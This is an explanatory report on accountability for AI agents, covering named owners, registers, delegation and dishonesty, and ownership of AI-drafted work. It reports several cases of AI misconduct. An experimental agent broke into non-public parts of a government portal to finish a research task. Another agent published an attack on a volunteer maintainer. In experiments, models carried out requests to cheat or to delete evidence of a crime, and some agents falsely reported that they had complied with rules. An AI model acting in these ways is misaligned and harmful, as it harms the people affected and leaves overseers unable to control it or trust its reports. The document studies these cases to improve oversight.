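In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while looking for a health statistic. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Tasks like this train models to find and analyse public information. The company never meant to release this model and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

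Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted a break-in at this particular portal, but someone there could probably have expected a model with internet access and reduced safeguards to try to get past a barrier somewhere. OpenAI's agents had apparently done so already. Hensley's *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (2026) summarises a New York Times report of attempts on a University of New Mexico digital library on 25 and 26 May and on a public data repository on 28 May. OpenAI confirmed the attempts, which seem to have failed. SnipVote's *For months, OpenAI's agent swarms have been attacking online databases* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, dates such probing back to at least March.

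These attempts count against OpenAI only if it knew about them or should have known. OpenAI says it began reviewing earlier activity only after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers believe OpenAI employees found out about its agents' activity on a German wiki and shut the agents down, but this does not establish whether they knew before the Medicare breach. If they did not, OpenAI's best defence is that it was unaware, but it seems culpable for not knowing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the later review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Even if only one run in a million led to an attempted break-in, a billion runs would produce about a thousand attempts. A company operating at that scale has to expect rare behaviour and look for it.

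Reviewing what AI agents have done is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on having its models search past activity. But a company can limit what its models can reach without reading every run. OpenAI has since added network restrictions, more monitoring and controls to block live internet access. The speed with which it added them suggests they were available in June, though American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of negligence, because companies might then be reluctant to make them.

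OpenAI was also slow to disclose the breach. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later. On 10 September, after another 29 days, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message the next day. The first delay looks like poor supervision, but the second is harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew about the breach.

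Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it now thinks it better to give notice with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI's account was still unsettled after the delay. Its September email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response. In October, Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had rated two further incidents "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

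The Australian government was also slow to pass the news on, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI's email. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly.

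ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) notes that it was still unclear at that point whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Unauthorised access offences usually require intent, and nobody seems to have intended the access. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had already led a review of the incident, whose *Terms of Reference* covered whether existing offences and liabilities were sufficient. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

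Such an offence would make tracing part of criminal law. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". A company in OpenAI's position could no longer defend itself by saying it had intended no harm. It could still argue that it had taken reasonable steps, but that would be hard if it had not been watching what its agents did.

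## Giving an agent a named owner who can act

An agent that runs every night keeps acting long after someone starts it. Over the months, its job may change, its permissions may grow and the person who set it up may leave. Many organisations therefore record one person as answerable for each agent, so that anyone who notices it deleting the wrong files, for example, knows whom to call.

The named owner also makes decisions that would otherwise be nobody's job. When a project ends, its agent may keep access to student records for years because no one is assigned to switch it off. Microsoft warns administrators that, without an assigned person, nobody is accountable when an agent accumulates excessive permissions or needs to be suspended.

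Suppose the university keeps a coding agent on its enrolment service and names the head of student systems as its owner. The head must be able to do five things:

- **Know what the agent is for.** An agent that reads students' home addresses may be working normally if it sends letters, but not if it fixes code.
- **See what it does**, in a form the head can follow.
- **Limit its permissions**, or get someone to limit them quickly.
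- **Stop it** without first having to win an argument with another department.
- **Answer for it** when something goes wrong.

### From registration to retirement

The first step is to make a register of every agent in use, including those that staff set up themselves and those that came with purchased software. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends a central system that issues agents' identities and tracks them. This is much better than a voluntary spreadsheet, because an unregistered agent can't log in.

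Each agent also needs its own account, separate from any employee's. If the coding agent logs in as the developer, the records will show that the developer deleted a file even if the agent did it. IMDA wants the log to record whether the agent was acting for a particular person or independently at the time.

The next step is to name an owner and a deputy. The owner should understand why the agent exists and be senior enough to stop it, and is often not the person who built it. The deputy needs the same power because the agent keeps running when the owner is on holiday.

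The owner then sets limits on what the agent may do. As a rule of thumb, IMDA says that people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. In a stricter example from its case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. The system blocks anything outside those limits and logs the attempt.

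A review date forces somebody to look at the agent again. It works best if the agent's access expires on that date unless the owner renews it, so that a forgotten agent loses its access. If the date only triggers a reminder email, the agent will keep its access after the owner has lost interest in it.

Finally, the organisation needs a rule for when the owner leaves. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* says that a departing employee's agents keep their permissions and pass to that employee's manager, who isn't told unless administrators have set up notifications. (Another Microsoft page lists the transfer itself as a task for administrators to configure, so it would be wise to test the process with a dummy account.) A safer rule is that the deputy takes over until a new owner has reviewed the agent's purpose and permissions and accepted responsibility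 for it. If nobody does, the organisation should switch the agent off, cancel its credentials and keep its logs.

The register entry for the enrolment agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Sign that it is a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fixes faults in the enrolment code | "Productivity" |
| Identity | Its own account | It shares a developer's login |
| Owner | Head of student systems | The owner learns of the agent from the register |
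| Deputy | Senior programmer on the service | The deputy has no access to the stop control |
| Scope | May propose changes, may not release them or read student records | "As required" |
| Review date | 1 March, when access expires | The date has passed and the agent still runs |

### Four schemes for naming a person

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework divides responsibility among several groups, including the leaders who set permitted uses, the teams that build the agent and the employees who use its output. At the accounting firm PwC Singapore, for example, a "use case owner" is accountable for the responsible use and human oversight of a report-drafting system, while subject specialists check each draft.

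The framework is less strict about what an agent's identity should point to, accepting a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A supervising agent can't be held accountable, so an organisation that chooses one has to trace the chain of supervision up to a person. A department is only slightly better, because someone in it still has to respond when contacted.

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act is stricter, requiring deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to individuals with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and university admissions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The duty belongs to the deployer, so a company that appoints an untrained overseer is itself in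 breach. It will not cover most of the agents that companies now use to write software because, as Farrag and Saber point out, the Act does not classify coding agents as high-risk.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID service gives agents identities and attaches people to them. Each agent must have a "sponsor", who answers for its purpose and decides whether it should continue. Confusingly, Microsoft uses "owner" for an optional technical administrator who looks after settings and credentials, so the sponsor is closer to a named owner in the ordinary sense.

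Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records in September that sponsors can disable an agent but only a technical owner or administrator can switch it back on. This is sensible because stopping an agent in a hurry should be easy, while restarting it should require a second opinion. Sponsors can't change an agent's settings, however. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes logs of administrative changes and sign-ins, which would show a sponsor when the agent logged in but not whether its work was any good.

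Microsoft allows employees, guests from outside the organisation and some kinds of group to be sponsors. An employee who creates an agent without naming a sponsor usually becomes its sponsor automatically. If the sponsor is a group, every member has the sponsor's rights. This helps cover absences, but each member can easily assume that another is watching the agent.

The oldest of the four schemes, the UK's Senior Managers regime, has applied to banks since 2016 and is not about AI. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to hold individual bankers to account, partly because it was unclear who had been in charge of what. The regime makes firms settle this in advance. Regulators approve people for the most senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager for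 not taking the steps to prevent it that someone in that position could reasonably have taken.

In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts afterwards. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer at the time, £81,620. Although a company in the same group as TSB had done much of the technical work, the regulator held Abarca responsible for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed this supplier properly.

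| Scheme | Whom it names | Force | Who faces the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore framework | A person, department or supervising agent | Voluntary | The organisation, under other laws |
| Article 26(2) | Natural persons | Binding for high-risk systems | The deployer |
| Microsoft sponsor | A user or group | The software requires one at creation | Whoever the employer decides |
| Senior Managers regime | An individual in a defined role | Binding in finance | The individual and the firm |

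Only the Senior Managers regime exposes the named person to a penalty from outside the organisation. Few organisations would want a regulator to approve the owner of every coding agent, but they could adopt the regime's written statement of responsibilities. The statement also protects the owner, because it shows the limits of what they agreed to take on.

None of these schemes guarantees that the person on record is paying attention. If a system requires a sponsor before it creates an agent, nearly 100 per cent of sponsor fields will be filled in even if half the sponsors have forgotten their agents. An organisation can get a more accurate figure by drawing 30 agents at random from its login records, rather than from the register, and calling their owners. An agent counts as owned if the person who answers can say what it does and how to stop it. If 24 of the 30 pass, the true share is probably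 between about two thirds and nine tenths, which is precise enough to show whether there is a problem.

### The agent that nobody claimed

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free and widely used software library for drawing charts. Shambaugh could not find out who was running the agent. *12th February 2026* (Willison, 2026) describes how an account named crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, proposed a small speed improvement to the library. An AI had clearly written the proposal, and Shambaugh closed it.

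The project requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that he also rejected the agent's change because he had written up the improvement as an exercise for beginners, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

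On the day the attack appeared, Shambaugh spent hours drafting his own account of it, but he had nobody to complain to. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people run agents on their own machines. Shambaugh later pieced together the agent's activity on GitHub and found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours, publishing the attack about eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The activity did not show whose agent it was, so he asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the deployer as unknown.

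The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" and had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator had told the agent to find software projects and submit code, then gave it very little guidance, with typical messages like "Respond how you want." The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and Shambaugh found this believable. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

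This agent had an owner in the sense that one person knew its purpose and could change its instructions or switch it off, but that person did not check what it was doing or answer for it. An anonymous apology doesn't count as answering for it, since nobody can question or penalize its author. The operator could have turned the agent off on the first day, although the agent argued, in a comment that Shambaugh reproduces, that a boss can dismiss a subordinate while an operator can do little more to an agent than add a note to its instructions.

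Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* argued that the evidence pointed to a careless individual rather than a malicious machine. That seems right about blame, since the operator told the agent to have strong opinions and not to back down, then left it unsupervised with a blog. Shambaugh was more worried that people in his position could not find the person responsible. He called for rules on identifying agents and tracing their owners, and for a requirement that platforms enforce them.

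A company's register would not have helped him, because the operator was apparently a private person with no employer to keep one. Platforms are better placed to identify such operators. GitHub could require a verified contact for every automated account, keep it private, and release it in response to a valid legal demand. Harmless hobbyists would lose some privacy, and a determined harasser could evade the requirement by pretending to be human. But MJ Rathbun's operator made little effort to disguise the agent as a person, so the requirement might well have worked in this case.

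### One owner for hundreds of agents

An organisation can follow every step above and still end up with one employee who owns 300 agents. If each agent needs only 20 minutes of attention a month, that is 100 hours, well over half of a full-time job. An employee with other work to do will not spend those hours, and an outsider will then learn almost nothing from seeing the owner's name in the register.

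The usual reply is that a person can own a system, or a batch of decisions, without checking each action. The 300 agents may be copies of six designs, with the same instructions and permissions. If so, they probably share the same faults, and an owner can fix every copy of a design by correcting that design. Senior managers in banks already answer for far more decisions than they could read. Their duty is to take reasonable steps, such as setting limits, checking samples and acting on warnings.

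The comparison with banks is only partly convincing, because a senior manager with 300 staff has 300 people who can notice a problem and who may lose their jobs if they keep quiet. An owner of 300 agents has no such help unless the organisation pays for it, and so has to rely more on the limits and the sampling.

Random sampling is better at catching frequent errors than rare ones. Suppose agents handle 10,000 requests a month and the owner reads 100 of them at random. If 5 per cent of the requests went wrong, the owner is more than 99 per cent likely to see at least one failure. If one in a thousand went wrong, the chance is only about 10 per cent. Sampling therefore works well for frequent, minor errors that someone can correct later, but it is a poor way to prevent a rare disaster.

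Dayos, a business automation company that IMDA describes, divides its agent's work in the computer support department on roughly this basis:

| Share of requests | Example | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | The agent acts alone, and a designated reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer must approve it |
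| 10% | Security changes | The agent does not touch them |

Batch ownership is reasonable for the password resets because the company can reverse all of them. The engineers who approve repairs, however, approve one action at a time, and each approval takes up some of their limited capacity to check properly.

An owner of a large system should therefore be responsible for the limits, the sample size and the response to the findings. They should also be able to refuse another agent when they don't have time to look after it. IMDA suggests tracking how often human overseers reject or change what agents do, since a very low rate may mean that the overseers are approving everything automatically, though it may also mean that the agents are good. But if someone has owned 300 agents for a year without narrowing a permission or retiring an agent, their manager should ask when they last reviewed the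 agents.

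## Giving instructions: how delegation can make dishonesty easier

A named owner can limit what an agent can access, but whoever gives it a task also sets its goal. An agent with permission to file expense claims can file false ones, even if nobody asked it to lie. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. It reports 13 experiments, in four main studies, with more than 8,000 participants.

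### The die-roll experiments

The first two studies used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported each result, and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In study 1, which had 597 participants, one group reported the rolls themselves. Three other groups had to leave the reporting to a simple computer program, and each instructed it differently:

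- **Explicit rules:** participants specified what the program should report for each number, for example a 6 whenever the die showed a 2.
- **Training examples:** they chose one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from, which were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes.
- **A goal:** they set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and the program altered the rolls to reach a total that matched the setting.

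| Who reported the rolls | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program following explicit rules | about 75% |
| A program learning from examples | about 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | about 15% |

Participants in study 1 could not choose whether to delegate, so its results can't be explained by dishonest people being more inclined to do so. In study 2, 801 new participants had the same task, but delegation was optional. About half of those with the option delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in study 1.

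Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's wish to profit without seeing themselves as dishonest. People who write explicit rules have to spell out every lie. If they can turn a dial towards profit instead, they only express a preference and the program produces the false numbers, so they get the extra money and can tell themselves they never asked for a lie.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers asked participants about feelings such as guilt and got no clear answer. It also doesn't fully explain why honesty still fell by about 20 percentage points with explicit rules, which left no room for denial. Handing over the task may itself make cheating easier. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* compares delegation to "a buffer that lowers your own moral accountability".

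The 15 per cent figure should be read with some care, because six of the dial's seven positions counted as cheating. A participant who picked a position at random would have looked dishonest 86 per cent of the time. But random choices would have put only 14 per cent of participants at full profit, and far more chose it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, reports that between a third and a half of the cheaters in this group cheated as much as they could.

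### Written instructions to people and machines

People usually instruct today's agents in ordinary language. In study 3, 390 participants wrote instructions for the die-roll task, one set for a human agent and one for a chatbot. Another 975 people acted as the human agents, and the language model GPT-4 was the first machine agent. The participants judged that about a quarter of their own instructions asked for some cheating. That share was roughly the same as with explicit rules and far smaller than with the dial. Independent raters put it at 40 per cent, mainly because they thought more of the instructions hinted at a little cheating.

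Participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people. Study 4 replaced the die with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35 per cent tax on it would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0 per cent of their income and machine agents slightly less, 82.9 per cent, but raters who read the instructions saw no difference.

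The agents themselves behaved very differently when someone asked them to cheat as much as possible:

| Task | Human agents who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax game | 26% | 61% |

Human agents refused dishonest instructions even though the researchers paid them to do what the writer wanted. Both people and GPT-4 followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time, so the human agents were not simply unwilling to follow instructions.

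Replacing a human assistant with an AI agent can therefore increase cheating even if managers don't ask for more of it, because the agent is less likely to refuse. In the die-roll task, 55 of the 390 instructions to machines were requests for full cheating, or about 141 per 1,000. At the compliance rates above, human agents would carry out about 59 of those 141 requests, and GPT-4 would carry out about 131.

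The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. In the die-roll task, Llama complied with 79 per cent of the fully dishonest requests and the other models with 98 per cent. The researchers then tried to prevent this by adding one of three messages:

- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity
- a reminder that misreporting a die roll, or income in the tax game, is dishonest
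- a ban on misreporting it "under any circumstances"

They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that users don't normally see, or at the end of the user's instruction. The ban at the end of the user's instruction worked best in both tasks. In the die-roll task, nothing else stopped the three newer models from complying most of the time, whereas GPT-4 usually refused after any of the messages. In the tax game, the two reminders also usually worked if they came at the end of the user's instruction, except with Llama.

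### Newer models

All four models are now old. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and the others in 2024, and the researchers ran the die-roll guardrail tests in January 2025. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of these tasks with newer models.

The closest test, *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026), used a much more dramatic scenario. It had 16 models monitor staff messages at a fictional company. An employee who had found evidence of fraud wrote that he was trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then told the model that the employee had been "taken care of... permanently" and asked it to delete his messages. Twelve models complied in at least five of their ten runs. GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never complied, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in every run.

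Claude 3.5 Sonnet took part in both experiments. It refused every request to cover up a violent crime but carried out nearly all the requests to lie about die rolls. A model's refusal to help with something terrible is therefore poor evidence that it will refuse to inflate a taxi fare. Rivasseau's test used a single scenario, and its prompt stressed profit and obedience to the chief executive, so it does not give a general compliance rate for the models tested or for later ones.

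### Human intermediaries and blame

People also delegate to other people to avoid responsibility for selfish decisions. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had participants repeatedly either decide how much money to share with a recipient or hire an agent to decide. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants tended to hire the agents who would give the least.

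In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A company that selects an agent only for its results could likewise choose a dishonest one without writing a dishonest instruction.

Delegating an unfair decision can also reduce the punishment for it. In an experiment in *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), the first of four players could divide 20 points equally, or keep 9, give 9 to a second player and leave the remaining two players with 1 each. The first player could also let the second player decide. One of the remaining two players could then give up 1 point to deduct up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

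First players who made the unfair choice themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If they delegated and the second player chose unfairly, they lost only 1.31, while the second player lost 3.96. First players seem to have anticipated this, because 56 per cent of them delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17 per cent when it wasn't. Delegating also earned them more on average than either of the other options.

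An AI agent has no points to lose, so it is more like a die than a second player. Bartling and Fischbacher also let first players delegate to a die with a 40 per cent chance of the unfair division. When the die produced that division, the first players lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when they chose it themselves. Using a die reduced their punishment by about 36 per cent, while using a person reduced it by about 69 per cent. People might treat an AI agent as something between a die and a person, since it appears to make choices, but this experiment cannot show whether they do.

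Intermediaries can attract blame even when they have no real power. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that people punished an intermediary more when the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes than when the first player chose directly. However, using an intermediary does not always protect the decision maker. In an experiment in Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the way spokespeople delivered the news.

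These experiments measure whom people punish, which is not always who deserves it. Someone who delegates an unfair decision to escape blame seems at least as culpable as someone who makes it openly.

### From small games to workplaces

Participants could earn at most 25 cents by cheating in the die-roll task. Köbis and colleagues cite earlier research in which behaviour in such tasks predicted fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. This is good evidence that lying for small sums is linked to dishonesty elsewhere, but it concerns people who report for themselves rather than delegate. Employees who delegate have more to gain from cheating but could also lose their jobs, so the effect at work could be larger or smaller.

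A more important difference is that participants in the dial experiment could raise their profit only by misreporting, whereas at work there are usually honest ways to meet a goal. A sales agent told to increase revenue can write better emails, so setting that goal is not the same as asking for fraud. The experiment therefore does not show that 85 per cent of managers with profit targets want their agents to cheat.

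When a goal can be met honestly, the person who set it can more easily deny having wanted it met dishonestly. Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-sharing company whose profit-maximising algorithm prompted drivers to relocate, which created artificial shortages and raised fares, though probably nobody had instructed it to do this.

Some workplace instructions come closer to asking for a lie. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) contains 40 workplace scenarios, each with one version that only makes a result attractive and another that requires it, as in "We must ensure that the analysis shows statistical significance". Whoever gives this instruction leaves the agent no honest way to comply if the result is not significant.

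Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegating made people behave better in a game about avoiding a shared loss. In both of Köbis and colleagues' studies with written instructions, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Employers could let people do so, at least for tasks where a false report would be tempting.

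### Instructions for an expenses report

Suppose an employee returns from a work trip to Chicago and asks an agent to prepare the expenses claim. A vague instruction would be: "Do my Chicago expenses and get me back as much as you can." An explicit one might be:

> Prepare my expenses claim for the Chicago trip. Include only costs that have a receipt and that the travel policy allows. Do not invent or change any date, amount or purpose. List anything you are unsure about, and do not submit the claim until I have read it.

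The two instructions lead to the same claim if every receipt is in order. They differ when something is missing or over the limit:

| What the agent finds | What it might do with the vague instruction | What the explicit instruction requires |
|---|---|---|
| A dinner for two with no names on the receipt | Call it a client dinner | Ask who was there |
| A taxi ride without a receipt | Estimate the fare | Leave it out and tell the employee |
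| A $75 meal when the limit is $60 | Spread the cost over two days | Claim $60 |

The vague instruction can be honest, because the employee may only want everything they are entitled to. In that case, they lose nothing by adding "that the travel policy allows". If they don't want to add it because the claim might be smaller, they are hoping for a false claim.

An employee who leaves the limits out of their instructions should answer for that choice. If the agent invents a client dinner, having asked only for a good result is a poor defence, because the employee set the goal and would receive the money. They may sincerely not have realised that an agent could do this, but they can still be at fault for not knowing. An employee who stated the limits clearly is much less at fault if the agent ignores them, though they still have to read the expense claim.

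The employer should keep the employee's original instruction and any later messages to the agent with the claim. A follow-up such as "Can you get it a bit higher?" may matter more than the original request. The record also protects honest employees by showing when the agent broke a limit they had set. It should include the system prompt, since the employer may have told the agent to maximise reimbursements without the employee's knowledge.

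The employer can also set its expenses software to add a ban on false entries to the end of every request. Köbis and colleagues doubt that such bans are practical at scale, because someone has to write one for each task. This is a serious problem for a general-purpose assistant, but it hardly matters for a tool that only prepares expenses.

An agent may break even an explicit limit and then not admit it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports of agents that had broken rules in simulated work. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied after 12 of the 20 violations examined, and Qwen 3.8 27B after none of 10. The employee should therefore check the claim against the receipts instead of asking the agent whether it followed the policy.

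## Keeping a sense of ownership over drafted text, code and analyses

An employee who has checked every receipt may still feel that the expenses claim is the agent's work. This hardly matters for an expenses claim, which is finished once the employer pays it, but it could matter more for a report, program or analysis that someone has to defend and correct for months afterwards. In most studies, psychological ownership (the feeling that a piece of work is one's own) falls when an AI does more of the work. It is much less certain whether people then take worse care of it.

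### Writing

Much of the early research concerned writing. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) ran two studies, with 30 and 96 participants, for *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*. Participants signed postcards that they had written themselves, or that the language model GPT-3 had written and they had only edited or chosen. They did not feel they owned the model's text, but they often didn't declare the AI as its author. The researchers call this the AI ghostwriter effect. It appeared even when the model imitated the participant's own style.

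The second study compared the AI with a supposedly human ghostwriter. Participants were more willing to accept that a human ghostwriter owned the text, which widened the gap between who they felt owned it and whom they credited publicly. Evidently, people also put their own names on text they believe another person wrote. Both studies took place before journals had rules on declaring AI use, so participants might behave differently today. Still, signing a document is poor evidence that the signer feels they own it.

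*Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) examined whether people feel more ownership of AI-written text when they write longer prompts. In the first experiment, 32 participants each produced four short stories about three given nouns. They wrote one story themselves, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the others from prompts of set lengths. Participants then answered four questions about their ownership of each story, including how responsible they felt for it, and their answers were averaged into a score from 1 to 7.

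| What the participant wrote | Who wrote the story | Average ownership |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt of 3 words | The AI | 1.96 |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | The AI | 3.95 |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | The AI | 4.65 |
| The story itself, 150–200 words | The participant | 6.31 |

Most of the gain in ownership came from the first 50 to 100 words of the prompt. Participants' comments suggest that longer prompts made them think more about the plot. The second experiment allowed longer prompts still, but ownership levelled off once the prompt was roughly as long as the story. A follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, looked at ways for software to encourage longer prompts.

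People's sense of ownership also depends on which part of the writing the AI does. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), people felt less ownership of an essay when ChatGPT was the main writer than when they were the main writer or wrote alone. In *From Planning to Revision* (2026), Gero, Long and colleagues had 253 people write short essays with AI help at different stages. Help with planning lowered ownership only slightly, while help with drafting lowered it most.

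Interviews support the same conclusion. *PeerPen* (2026) studied a tool that helps people reply to others on mental health forums. One participant felt most secure in their ownership when they wrote a reply first and the AI improved it. Another, who had mainly cleaned up the AI's text, said it would have worked better to write the reply themselves and have the AI clean it up.

### Code

A programmer might keep a sense of ownership over code that an AI wrote. *Exploring Emerging Norms of AI Disclosure in Programming Education* (2026) points out that programmers' sense of ownership often depends on integrating, debugging and testing code rather than on writing each line.

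In *Whose Code Is It?*, Seo, Deldari and Mentis (2026) gave the same developers minimal help, substantial suggestions and complete code from an AI assistant. Possession, the sense that the code was theirs, fell each time the AI contributed more. Their identification with the code held up under substantial suggestions and dropped sharply only when the AI wrote everything. Felt responsibility, however, had already declined between minimal help and substantial suggestions. A developer can therefore identify with the code as much as before while feeling less responsible for it.

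Developers also became less comfortable claiming ownership of the code in front of technical reviewers, but they were just as willing as before to describe how they had made it and to accept accountability for it in live systems.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Tag and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment comparing AI help with ordinary web search. It analysed 55 computing students, mostly beginners, who had 30 minutes for three programming tasks. Students with ChatGPT said that 45 per cent of the code they submitted was their own, compared with 81 per cent for students with Google and no AI. The ChatGPT group's code scored 89 per cent on automatic tests, and the Google group's scored 69 per cent.

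The 45 per cent average may describe few of the students. Of the 29 who had ChatGPT, 15 pasted in the task and accepted the answer, while 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The paper doesn't compare ownership between these two groups, but individual answers varied widely, which would be consistent with a large difference between them.

*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students who had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. In a survey of 33 of the students, the median student claimed half of the ideas but only a fifth of the code, and 27 per cent agreed that the code was truly theirs. One student wrote, "I was the engineer of the construction, and the AI was the bricklayer."

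That description is too generous to many of the students. The assignment required a specification, a document setting out what the code should do, for each part of the program before any code was written. The course taught a method that treats the specification as the human contribution, but the rules did not say who had to write it. Agents wrote at least 69 per cent of the specifications, one of them after a prompt that consisted only of "you can write the spec". For the 15 students whose own commits (saved changes) recorded who had written the code, the share they claimed was unrelated to the record.

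Most students also doubted that they understood what they had delivered:

- 58 per cent disagreed that they could explain any part of the code to a colleague.
- 61 per cent did not know where each feature was in the code.
- 55 per cent could not change the code without the agent.

These are the students' own judgements, which nobody tested. The median student had read 30 per cent of the generated code before committing it, but 17 of the 33 felt responsible for its defects, including six who said they couldn't modify it without the agent.

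The assignment was extreme, and several students blamed the size target and the deadline for their lack of review. Employees using simpler tools may stay more involved in their code. *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant*, by Weisz, Kumar and colleagues (2025), surveyed 669 users of an assistant at IBM, and only 2 to 4 per cent reported using its output without modification. But the developers used that assistant mainly to understand code, so the survey is weak evidence about agents that deliver whole features.

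### Analyses and reports

There is little evidence on analyses and reports. The closest experiment is *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* by Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in which 800 people, recruited online, prepared for a negotiation over food aid. They had 15 minutes to study 15 documents about a refugee camp whose commander controlled access. One group worked without AI, a second had a chatbot, and a third received a finished AI analysis organised under headings that professional negotiators use. A fourth started with the same headings but no text, and the AI filled in the text under them as participants chose what to ask.

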